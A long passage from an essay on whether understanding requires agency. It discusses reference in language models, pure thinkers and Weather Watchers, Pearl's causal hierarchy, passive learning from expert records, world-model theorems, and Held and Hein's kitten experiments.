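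Tyler Burge added the example of a patient who complains that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis, because that is what his doctor and everyone else mean by the word. Putnam and Burge are externalists, which means they think that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on her surroundings and her community.

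Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models Refer?* (2023), apply externalism to language models. In another of Putnam's examples, an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, and its trail isn't a picture of him. A language model has never interacted with Churchill either, and its only input is text. But people who had met him or heard him on the radio wrote about him, others wrote about what they had read, and the model learned from the result. A similar chain connects a schoolchild today to Churchill. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer, even though the model has never interacted with the things they refer to.

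It may also not be enough. On Saul Kripke's account of names, someone who picks up a name must intend it to refer to the same person as it did for the speaker they learned it from, and it isn't clear that a system that predicts words intends anything. An externalist could drop this condition and require only that the system keep using the name as its sources do.

Even if a model's words refer, reference alone doesn't amount to much understanding. Putnam could talk about elms while knowing almost nothing about them, and Burge's patient can talk about arthritis despite having a false belief about what it is. Externalism does answer the complaint that a model's statements about the tides can't explain them because they aren't about the tides. We would still have to find out whether the explanations are any good in the usual way, by checking them and asking what-if questions.

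In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière focus more on what happens inside the model. A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and we can ask what makes a vector about elms, just as Harnad asked what makes a symbol about horses. Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding: a link to the thing represented, to perception and movement, to other representations, to what the partners in a conversation share, or to a body of facts. They argue that only the link to the thing represented is at issue. They think a system can have that link without a body or a camera, and that having both does not guarantee it.

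Their solution draws on theories that define representation by function. A cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly goes past. On these theories, the cell represents flies because it carries information about them and because frogs with such cells caught more flies and had more offspring. In a language model, the training that follows word prediction can play the role of natural selection. People rate the model's answers, partly for truth, and training strengthens whatever inside the model produced the good ones. If a pattern in the vectors carries information about elms, and persists because it makes answers about elms correct, then it has the function of tracking elms.

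Mandelkern and Linzen thus ground reference in the history of words in a community, whereas Mollo and Millière ground it in the model's own history of correction. Someone who thinks understanding requires agency could appeal to the second account, because a model has to produce an answer before anyone can correct it. Perhaps that is a minimal form of acting and learning from the result. But people who have seen elms provide the result, and the model need not choose its answers with the aim of learning anything.

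### Pure thinkers

On all these accounts, somebody has to be in contact with the world, even if it isn't the thinker. Chalmers argues that thought in general doesn't require even that. He is replying to critics who say that language models don't think because genuine thought requires senses and the models have none. He states the requirement as the claim that, necessarily, whatever thinks at a given time was able to sense then or earlier. "Or earlier" allows for someone who goes on thinking after losing the ability to sense.

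Chalmers defines a pure thinker as a being that thinks but has never been able to sense. The definition is strict, because input from the environment, sensory experience and picture-like representation each count as sensing, as does awareness of one's own body. He adds that his arguments would work just as well if the thesis also covered movement, so they bear on agency.

The idea is old. In the eleventh century Avicenna described a man created fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that this man would affirm his own existence, but not that of his limbs or of anything outside him. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he would see if someone uncovered his eyes. Even Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the human intellect that wasn't first in the senses, thought that angels could think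 without senses.

Chalmers begins with a system that has no inputs or outputs and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one and one make two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a system. Chalmers then relies on the principle that if something is conceivable at first sight, it is possible unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think either that we weren't really conceiving it or that in this case conceivability doesn't show possibility. Anyone who denies that pure thinkers are possible therefore has to produce a defeater.

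The example of the primes is useful because it involves understanding as well as thought. If we multiply together all the primes on any list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The primes 2, 3 and 5 give 31, which is itself prime. The first six primes give 30,031, which is 59 times 509. A being that follows this understands *why* no list of primes is complete. It can also answer what-if questions about the proof. For instance, if we forgot to add one, every prime on the list would divide the result, and the proof would fail. It is hard to see how having hands or eyes would add to this understanding.

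Chalmers considers whether any theory that ties thought to something beyond the pure thinker rules out pure thinkers. Each theory has a weak form about some thoughts and a strong form about all thoughts. Only a strong form would rule out pure thinkers, and he finds good support only for the weak forms.

Concept empiricists such as Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz hold that all human concepts have a sensory basis. This is more plausible for the concept *red* than for the concept *two*, and Chalmers thinks current research favours non-sensory representations in abstract subjects such as mathematics. Even if all human concepts are sensory, a machine's concepts might be different, as Barsalou allows.

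Externalism has a similar limit. Perhaps nobody can think about water without some connection to water, and someone who relies on other people for the meaning of a number word may owe part of her thought to them. But Putnam's and Burge's examples give no reason to suppose that a being that relied on nobody would need an environment to think that two plus two is four.

Chalmers and Andy Clark proposed the next candidate in 1998. They argued that the mind can extend into the world, so that a forgetful man's notebook may be part of his memory, because it does for him what processes inside the head do for other people. They assume that some thinking goes on inside the head without a notebook, so their argument can't show that all thinking is extended.

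That leaves the strong embodied view, on which all thinking consists partly in bodily processes, and the strong enactive view, on which it consists partly in motor action. Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour the weak versions, and he finds it implausible that arithmetic requires an ability to move. An enactivist such as Ezequiel Di Paolo would hardly disagree about arithmetic, but he might well say that nothing means anything to a system that doesn't have to keep itself going, and the arithmetic example doesn't refute that. Chalmers leaves arguments that thought requires biology for another occasion.

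Chalmers also allows that arithmetical thought may have to involve *mental* action. If proving a theorem involves the same minimal mental agency that Hills attributes to drawing an inference, then he has shown at most that thought doesn't need outward action.

### What a pure thinker would miss

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have concepts besides those of numbers, such as *cause*, *law*, *object* and *truth*. It could use these to think about a world outside itself. It might suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* that obey certain laws. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of what causes them.

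Chalmers concedes that such a thinker would lack a good deal. It could not fully grasp sensory concepts such as *red*, *loud* and *painful*, or concepts of bodily action such as *walking* and *dancing*, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. It could describe space mathematically but would miss whatever perception adds to our idea of space. It could not point to something it perceived and think "that". It would probably have no concept of Barack Obama or of water either, because those concepts seem to require some connection to the man and the substance.

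Arguably, a bigger problem for understanding is that a pure thinker can form many hypotheses about the outside world but has little evidence for choosing among them. If it happened to think of the correct laws of motion, it would have no reason to prefer them to their many rivals. It would be strange to say that it understood motion, even if it could derive all the right consequences.

Chalmers's pure thinker/talker is better placed than a pure thinker because it can also understand and produce language, which reaches it as digital text or by a kind of telepathy. It can learn from testimony, notice patterns in what it receives, and work out what sort of world might produce them. When it reads that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it can begin to think about Obama, much as people who know him only from newspapers do. If someone says "that person is hungry", it can think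 about that person too, by way of the speaker. Chalmers argues that having text as their only input would not prevent language models from being thinker/talkers, though he leaves open whether they think.

A thinker/talker can use the word "red" knowledgeably, as people born blind do, but it would still lack what a sighted person gets from seeing red. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she gains a new experience and a new concept. If she is an ordinary human, this may help her with questions about colour that she used to find difficult. But if she is an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that she can now answer any question she couldn't answer inside the room, and Chalmers suggests that at best she will answer more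 quickly.

If we measure understanding by explanations, predictions and what-if answers, Mary may lack an experience without lacking any understanding. The bicycle case is similar. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, so that the bicycle leans left. Most cyclists do this without knowing it. A thinker/talker that had read some mechanics could explain the manoeuvre and say what would happen if the rider left it out, but it could not ride a bicycle. Chalmers calls what it lacks a practical kind of understanding. One could also call it a skill, and then lacking it matters no more here than the reader's fumbling with the ropes.

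### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the ground who perceive the weather, think about it and care a great deal about how it changes. They have no means of acting and aren't even disposed to act, but they still hope for sun and are glad when it comes.

Strawson meant the Weather Watchers as a counterexample to a theory of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes one version of the theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. By that definition, the Weather Watchers desire nothing. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the counterexample succeeds and adds a more familiar case, in which a mother wants her child to apologise without any prompting from her, so that her own inaction is part of what she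 wants.

An obvious defence is that a Weather Watcher *would* act if it had arms and believed that waving them would bring out the sun. According to Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007), Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first made it into an opera-goer. At most, the heap could acquire that disposition. Michael Smith replied to Strawson in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998), and Milligan cites him as a commentator who thinks it is a quibble to distinguish having a disposition from being disposed to acquire one.

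Milligan points out that a paralysed person is still an agent who keeps her dispositions to act, and is frustrated partly because she can't act on them. So the paralysed sailor may count as an agent even apart from her planning and talking. A Weather Watcher has never had such dispositions, yet it seems that one could understand a fair amount about weather. After enough seasons, it might predict rain from the shape of the clouds and explain to itself that moist air cools as it rises over the hills.

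Roughley goes further by removing pleasure and displeasure. His Disaffected Weather Watchers set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but have no feelings about the result. He thinks they must still have beliefs in order to want anything, because wanting something to be the case requires some idea of what it is for things to be the case. He adds that belief arguably does not depend on wanting. If so, one could remove their standards too, and they would still have beliefs about the weather but want nothing. An enactivist will ask why such a being would attend to the clouds instead of the pebbles at its feet. That is a reasonable question about how it acquired its beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs would disappear along with the wants.

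The Weather Watchers might still have some agency, such as the ability to do mental arithmetic, because by "action" Strawson means overt, public behaviour. But another of his examples suggests that understanding can arrive without even an inward effort. Someone who is stuck on a problem goes on holiday, where she swims and walks and gives it no thought. When she comes back, she sees where she went wrong. She did nothing to bring this about while she was away, though her work on the problem before she left may have been necessary.

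Still, Strawson does not side with those who think that machines understand. He thinks that only a being with experiences can have mental properties at all, and he reports a powerful intuition that only such a being can understand anything. He imagines two machines without experience that talk to people about their personal lives, one giving "kind" answers and the other "heartless" ones. The kind machine isn't really kind, he says, because there is no one there. He suggests that in the same sense a computer without experience doesn't really play chess. He admits that this is an intuition and that he has no argument for it. On his view, as on Jaeger's, restricting a machine without experience could not deprive it of any understanding.

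Chalmers also imagines his pure thinkers as conscious. In his slides for a debate at New York University, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he separates behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He thinks language models of that time may have had the behavior without the experience. Whether they *really* understood becomes, at some point, a question about how to use the word "understand".

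### How much a conceivable thinker proves

People can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Before chemistry, anyone could have imagined water that contained no hydrogen. Chalmers allows that scientists might similarly discover that all human thinking involves some underlying state *T*, and that *T* requires senses. One might then conclude that thinking *is* *T*, and that a Martian or a machine without *T* is only "schminking", which resembles thinking in every other way. Chalmers doubts that anyone has found a good candidate for *T*, and he thinks schminking would be on a par with thinking in most ways that matter.

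More troublingly, pure thinkers may be easy to conceive because the description leaves out the difficult part. We say that the system judges that one and one make two without saying what makes its inner states about numbers. Strawson describes a program that models the economy of Panama but could equally well model the wind around the Outer Hebrides if we read the shapes on the screen differently. Considered only as a structure, the program isn't about either. This may not matter much for arithmetic, which is arguably about structure anyway, but it matters more when a pure thinker supposes that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* in certain relations. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, given enough objects, there will always be relations among them with any structure one likes, so a purely structural description of the world is almost bound to be true. Chalmers can reply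 that his thinkers have the concepts of cause and law, and that far fewer relations are causal or lawful. But this reply requires those concepts to have a definite meaning in a being that has never been in contact with a cause outside itself.

If pure thinkers are nonetheless possible, the constitutive claim is false in its most general form, at least where agency means outward action, because it makes agency a part of understanding. Their possibility does much less to undermine the developmental claim. Chalmers himself thinks it very likely that a human being born without senses would never come to think. Avicenna's man appears fully formed, and Chalmers and Strawson also start with minds that already work. None of them explains how such a mind could come about. A language model is formed by a long process of training, and that process might produce understanding only if it included some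 acting.

The Weather Watchers are the most useful of these beings here because they at least have evidence. But they can only watch. They might see a barometer's needle fall, though they could never force it down, and it isn't obvious that any amount of watching could tell them what would happen if someone did.

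## Whether causes can be learned without intervening

If the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) is right, the Weather Watchers could never learn what causes what. In *Free Agents*, he points out that a system that learns from data may discover that Y usually follows X without learning why. Night follows day, for example, but day doesn't cause it. To tell whether X causes Y, one has to know what happens to Y when X is missing. That case often doesn't arise on its own, so somebody has to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. Mitchell concludes that causal knowledge comes from intervening, and that artificial general intelligence will not arise in systems that "only passively receive data".

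Mitchell requires less than Jaeger, since he thinks a program acting in a simulated environment might be enough. But his argument still counts against AI designs that only read and predict, such as Scientist AI. Plus Magazine attributes a similar belief to Bengio himself, that people can form a world model mainly because they act on their surroundings and see what happens.

The argument has two gaps. First, its premise is that the missing cases *often* don't arise, which supports the claim that watching often isn't enough, but not that it is never enough. Second, even where somebody has to prevent X, it doesn't follow that the learner must do it.

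New Savanna's *Intelligence requires agency* (2023) replies instead that training a language model already involves a small kind of agency, because the model predicts the next word and the training process adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. This reply seems weaker, because the prediction doesn't affect what the next word is and so doesn't test a cause in the way Mitchell has in mind.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

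The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the worry behind Mitchell's argument precise by sorting questions into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates the lowest level, seeing, with the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A shop can learn this from its sales records. At the second level, doing, the shop asks what would happen if it doubled the price. It can't answer that from past sales alone, because customers may react to the new price in ways the records don't show. The third level, imagining, covers questions about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether my headache would have gone away if I hadn't taken the aspirin.

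The first level, seeing, concerns P(*y* | *x*), and the second, doing, concerns P(*y* | do(*x*)). These two probabilities differ for the barometer. The third level concerns P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that Y would have been *y* if X had been *x*, given that X was actually *x*′ and Y was actually *y*′.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that these levels are distinct. A structural causal model gives each variable a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and some background influences, along with probabilities for those influences. A complete model determines the answer to every question at all three levels. But according to the causal hierarchy theorem, if we know all the answers at one level and not the model that produced them, those answers almost never settle every question at a higher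 level. "Almost never" means that if we picked a model at random, from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of picking an exception would be zero.

We can never work out what an intervention would do from observed correlations alone. A hidden factor could be producing all of them, in which case setting one variable would not change the others.

Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and they agree in 80% of cases. X may cause Y, with a fair coin fixing X and Y copying X 80% of the time. Y may cause X in the same way. Or a hidden fair coin could fix X exactly, with Y copying the coin 80% of the time. All three hypotheses predict that both variables will be 1 in 40% of cases, both will be 0 in 40%, and each of the two mismatches will occur in 10%, so more observations wouldn't help to tell them apart. But the hypotheses predict different results when someone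 sets one of the variables.

| Hypothesis | How often Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 | How often X is 1 after someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden factor causes both | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an experimenter sets X to 1 in 100 trials and records Y each time. We should expect about 80 ones if X causes Y and about 50 if it doesn't. If we conclude that X causes Y when the count is above 65, chance will lead us to the wrong conclusion at most about once in a thousand such experiments.

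Now suppose that she publishes her notes and we read them. The count favours one hypothesis over the others by exactly as much for us as for her. Experimental data are still experimental when we read them in a scientific paper instead of collecting them ourselves. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about language models, whose training text is full of experiments.

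We have to trust her numbers and also her account of how she chose the values of X, which could be mistaken. If she set X to 1 only when she had reason to think that Y was about to be 1, the 80 ones are no evidence that X causes Y. This is a real disadvantage of relying on testimony, but scientists accept it whenever they use another laboratory's results.

The theorem also separates doing from imagining, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that intervening makes the difference. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug and ask how many of the patients who died without it would have survived if they had taken it. Nobody can run that experiment, because the patients are dead. The full model gives an answer, about 2%, but in general no number of drug trials would settle such a question without further assumptions about how the drug works. We are often asking this kind of question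 when we ask why a particular house burned down or cup spilled. If observers can't understand causes because their data don't settle questions at the second level, about interventions, then experimenters have the same problem at the third, about what would have happened otherwise.

### What an observer can use

The theorem is about what data establish on their own, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn readers not to take it as a general impossibility result. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say that the field needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. An observer with good reason to believe some of these assumptions can infer what an intervention would do without carrying it out.

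Time order is the most familiar source of help. If causes never come after their effects, and X always comes before Y, then Y doesn't cause X. This removes one of the three hypotheses, but a hidden factor could still cause both X and Y, which is why a barometer can fall before every storm without causing any of them.

A natural experiment can reveal whether Y causes X. Suppose something outside the system raises the share of cases in which Y is 1 to 90%. If Y causes X, the share in which X is 1 should rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If it doesn't, that share should stay at 50%. An observer can check which happened without intervening. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that a learner can in principle work out that Y causes X this way, even if it sees only the values of X after the change. The learner must know that the disturbance acted on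 Y and not on X.

Observers can also use assumptions about the structure of the system. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. If these two faults are unrelated across all cars, they will still be related among cars that won't start, because a car with a good battery must have something else wrong with it. Someone who sees this pattern can infer that the failure to start causes neither fault, provided she assumes that causal influences don't exactly cancel each other out, which statisticians call faithfulness. With only two variables there is no such pattern, so observers can't tell which one causes the other unless they assume something about the form of the relationship.

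All of these methods can go wrong, and an experiment is usually safer. But experiments rest on assumptions too. Someone who sets X has to assume that whatever led them to choose its value affected Y only through X. Researchers randomise their trials to make that assumption believable, but it is still an assumption. So watching and intervening differ partly in how much one has to assume.

Astronomy is a good test of how much people can learn about causes by observation alone, since astronomers have never been able to move the Moon. Goddu's *Suffused with causality* nevertheless puts how the Moon causes the tides first in its list of things that causal understanding enables people to grasp. Part of the evidence is a repeated natural experiment. The highest tides come around new and full moon, when the Sun and the Moon pull along the same line. The rest comes from physics. Bareinboim and colleagues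 say that where scientists have worked out the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute any causal information they want. For example, the Moon's tide-raising force falls with the cube of its distance, so scientists can calculate that moving the Moon twice as far away would reduce that force to an eighth, even though nobody will ever move it.

One could object that astronomers aren't pure observers, since people on Earth have rolled balls down slopes and swung pendulums, and Newton drew on mechanics that others had worked out by experiment. That seems right, so astronomy shows only that people can understand a system without intervening on that system, not that beings who had never intervened on anything could reach the same understanding. For the question about AI, though, the weaker result may be enough, because an AI can read about those experiments as well as about the Moon.

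### The intelligent tree

So far the observer has been someone who knows what a cause is and wants to find out which causes there are. Another question is whether a pure observer could have the idea of a cause in the first place. Michael Dummett considered this in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), thirty years before Strawson described his Weather Watchers. He thought that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from cases in which the cause is their own voluntary action. But he was inclined to think that we could have some kind of concept of cause "even if we were mere observers", like an intelligent tree, though it would differ from the concept we have now. He also thought that the tree would notice that causation has a direction in time.

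Other philosophers tie the concept of causation more closely to action. Georg Henrik von Wright held that we think of one thing as the cause of another when we think we could bring about the second by doing the first. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended a similar agency theory, on which A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Price later restated the theory's central idea as the claim that our ordinary notions of cause and effect are directly and essentially connected to our ability to intervene in the world.

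A common objection to the agency theory of causation is that it makes causation too human. Causes presumably existed before agents did, and many present causes, like the Moon, are beyond anyone's control. Menzies and Price reply that such cases resemble ones that agents can control, as an earthquake resembles a seismologist's model of one. Critics then ask how we could know that the model resembles the earthquake in the relevant way unless we already had some idea of what causes what.

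Even if the theory is true, it doesn't follow that only an agent can think about causes. The definition mentions what a free agent could do, and a being might understand that without being able to do anything itself. Menzies and Price might disagree, because they think we get the idea of bringing something about from our own experience of acting. But they also compare causation to a secondary quality such as colour, which puts the tree in much the same position as Mary in her black and white room. It might lack the experience of shaking things and still say correctly what would happen if someone shook its branches.

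There is a better reason to think that agency comes first. For Woodward, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, and an intervention is itself a kind of cause. In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014) think this circularity makes it mysterious how anyone starts to acquire causal knowledge, though it doesn't make the account false. They propose that we start from a more primitive notion, making something happen by acting, and can rationally build Woodward's notion out of it. This is a plausible account of how babies start, but a learner might be able to start in other ways. In *The Practical Arrow*, Price himself considers whether causal thinking could do without agency and cites Dummett as suggesting that it might.

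Dummett describes the tree as a mere observer, but he doesn't say that it has only wind and rain to observe. If people lived nearby, it would see them push gates open and light fires, and it would see that gates mostly stay shut and wood mostly doesn't burn when nobody interferes. It would then have watched thousands of interventions without performing one. A language model is more like this tree than like one that sees only wind and rain, because its training text comes from agents, who write a great deal about what they did and what happened next.

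### Learning from an expert's record

Pearl drew a pessimistic conclusion about AI from the three levels. In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, he says that a system that only optimises some property of its observed data, without reference to the world outside them, cannot get beyond the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues set out to test how much a passive learner can do if its data contain other people's experiments. This is like asking whether someone could become a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments, and then carry out new ones successfully.

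In the simplest test, a system of five variables, A to E, has a different causal structure in each episode. An expert program first sets each variable in turn and observes what changes. It is then given a target variable, which it makes as large as possible by setting whichever variable works best. The learner trains only by predicting the expert's actions from recorded episodes, in which D never affects E, even indirectly. After training, the learner controls new systems in which the strongest influence on E runs through D, so copying what worked in the recorded episodes won't be enough.

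The learner still got close to the best possible score. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched four simpler ones, two of which used only correlations. In a second test with ten variables, a cue told the learner which five mattered. It experimented on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination before. A follow-up test confirmed that the learner needed interventions on the new system and that observing the new variables wasn't enough, as we would expect from the hierarchy theorem. The theorem doesn't require the learner to carry out the interventions itself.

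Verbal explanations mattered in harder tasks. In one, each object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and the learner gets a reward for picking the object that is unique in the feature that counts, without being told which feature that is. In some of the training data, Lampinen and colleagues made the rewarded object unique in all three, so the learner could not work out from those examples which feature counted. Learners that had also trained to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each feature, and the same happened with colour and texture.

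The researchers then gave a version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It was given four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. It could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

These systems were small, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They expect models with some active training to be more robust, and cite experiments in which people and animals learn better by acting. The result still undermines the claim that a passive learner can pick up only correlations, though it applies only when somebody has intervened and the record shows it.

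Records of experts can also mislead, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a simple example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of what the expert opened and found, but nobody tells it where the prize was. When it watches the expert open box 1, it correctly concludes that the prize is there. Then the model gets a turn. With no idea where the prize is, it opens box 1 at random, and it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's. It is now certain of finding the prize, when the real chance is one half:

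P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The model has mistaken its own action for evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Ortega and colleagues also ran a longer version with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is a little erratic, playing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on the expert's play tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as it is otherwise, so the model should become less confident that machine 3 is the best. But the expert is six times as likely to play the best machine as any particular bad one. A model that treats its own play as the expert's therefore multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six and then divides them by three, so it becomes more confident in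 the machine despite losing. In two of the three runs printed in the paper, a model of this kind settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it played machine 3 in 19 out of 20 rounds and won only 5 times. When the model treated its own actions as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

Language models face a version of this problem because they continue text that includes their own earlier words. How serious it is depends on what else they can observe. If the conversation makes the hidden facts plain, delusion is unlikely. Ortega and colleagues show how to remove the delusion through training when an expert can say what he would have done at each step. When only a fixed set of records is available, they say that in general nobody knows how to solve the problem without assumptions about what the expert knew.

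Lampinen and colleagues succeeded with only a fixed set of records, probably mainly because the records in their five-variable task included all the information the expert acted on. The expert found out the structure by experimenting, and the learner could see the results. The expert with the boxes, however, acted on information that the record left out.

The delusion shows that a model can predict an expert perfectly and still misjudge what it can infer from its own actions. The model with the boxes made no mistakes while it only watched, and went wrong when it began to act on what it had learned. This is a good reason to be careful about turning a predictor into an agent. Some take the delusion to show that passive training leaves a model without any grasp of cause and effect, but it gives little reason to think that a predictor must become an agent before it can get anything right.

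### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind may seem to support Mitchell more directly, because they connect successful action with knowledge of how the world works. Richens and Everitt consider a system that must keep making good decisions after someone intervenes on its environment. The system is told what the intervention was but gets no chance to practise. They have in mind something like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

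The example with X and Y shows why. Suppose a system can accept or decline a bet that wins £1 if Y is 1 and loses £2 if Y is 0. The bet is worth taking only if the probability that Y is 1 exceeds two thirds. Someone sets X to 1 with probability *p* and to 0 otherwise. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and a perfect bettor starts accepting when *p* passes 7/9. If X doesn't cause Y, that probability stays at one half, and a perfect bettor always declines. Someone who saw only how the bettor's decisions change with *p* could therefore work out whether X causes Y and, from the point where they change, something about how strongly.

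The general proof uses the same idea to show that if a system makes the best possible decision under every mixture of a large class of interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its success. This holds for almost all decision problems in which the best decision depends on the environment. If the decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss some weak causes, but its error shrinks as the decisions improve. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for making good decisions after such interventions. One consequence, they say, is that there is no robust control without "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model.

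This result supports the case for agency less than it seems to, because of what it counts as an agent. The proof covers only tasks in which the decision has no effect on the environment, like classifying images. The system needs an objective, such as keeping its errors low, but its decisions don't have to change anything it later observes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to systems that do affect their environments, but the current proof applies to something much like a good forecaster.

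The second theorem is about agents that really do act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether a system could learn to achieve many different goals without learning a model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see all of it, that its rules don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. A goal may have several steps, which the agent has to complete in order. Suppose that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

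√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with δ of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.03 when *n* is 501. Agents that can manage longer tasks must therefore have better models.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. Richens and colleagues imagine a robot that can deal with a broken machine either by repairing it or by finding an engineer. If a competent robot goes to look for the engineer, we learn that the repair was less likely to succeed. From enough such choices, we can work out the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have a model of these probabilities, so acting doesn't guarantee that an agent has one.

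Even a very capable agent may have a gap in its causal knowledge. If the state of the environment at each moment includes both X and Y, an agent that knows how its actions change the two together could achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

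Both theorems show that if a system is capable enough, it has a model. Neither shows the converse, that a system with a good model must be a capable agent. Anyone who can pilot ships safely through a difficult channel must know its currents, but it doesn't follow that only pilots know them. Richens and colleagues mention that a system may have learned a model and still perform badly because it plans badly. They also say that their theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what an agent knows, or even the claim that it uses the model to plan.

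The theorems don't show that a learner has to act to acquire a model, either. When Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained the agent on a record of actions picked at random, none of which the agent had chosen. As the record grew longer, the agent learned to achieve longer goals, and the researchers could recover a more accurate model from its behaviour. The record did contain actions and their results, which is the kind of data Mitchell wants.

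Richens and Everitt add that no training objective can make up for data that don't determine the causal structure. An agent rewarded for adapting to new environments has an incentive to learn whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but it can't if its data fit both equally well. Acting is one way to get better data, and often the quickest. This fits Chai and Railton's modest claim in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) that agency can give AI systems capacities that passive ones lack. A passive system could still learn the causal direction from a record of the right experiments, while an agent that had never intervened on either variable might not.

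## What animals and people learn when they cannot act

A learner can in principle find out what causes what from a good record of other people's experiments. Animals and people may be able to learn this way, or their minds may develop properly only if they control some of their own experience. Psychologists have tried to find out which by giving two learners the same experience and letting only one of them control it.

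In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, and the other rode in a gondola that moved in step with the first, so both saw much the same thing. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just under one side and an apparent drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

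Held thought this showed that an animal has to move itself to develop visual skills. In a stable environment, each movement usually changes what the animal sees in a particular way, and he proposed that the animal learns to coordinate movement and vision by matching its movements with the sensations that follow. The passengers could move their legs and see the walls go by, but the two were unrelated.

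In *Rediscovering Richard Held*, Bermejo, Hüg and Ezequiel Di Paolo (2020) distinguish three roles that an animal's own movement might have in learning to perceive. Movement might help without being needed (contextual), be needed for the learning to happen (enabling), or be part of the learning itself (constitutive). These roles roughly match the enhancing, developmental and constitutive readings of the claim that understanding requires agency.

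Held's group took the enabling view, and a later experiment gave them some support. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the gondola carried it. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking but failed it with the other. Riding in the gondola therefore hadn't just made them timid, since the same kitten both passed and failed.

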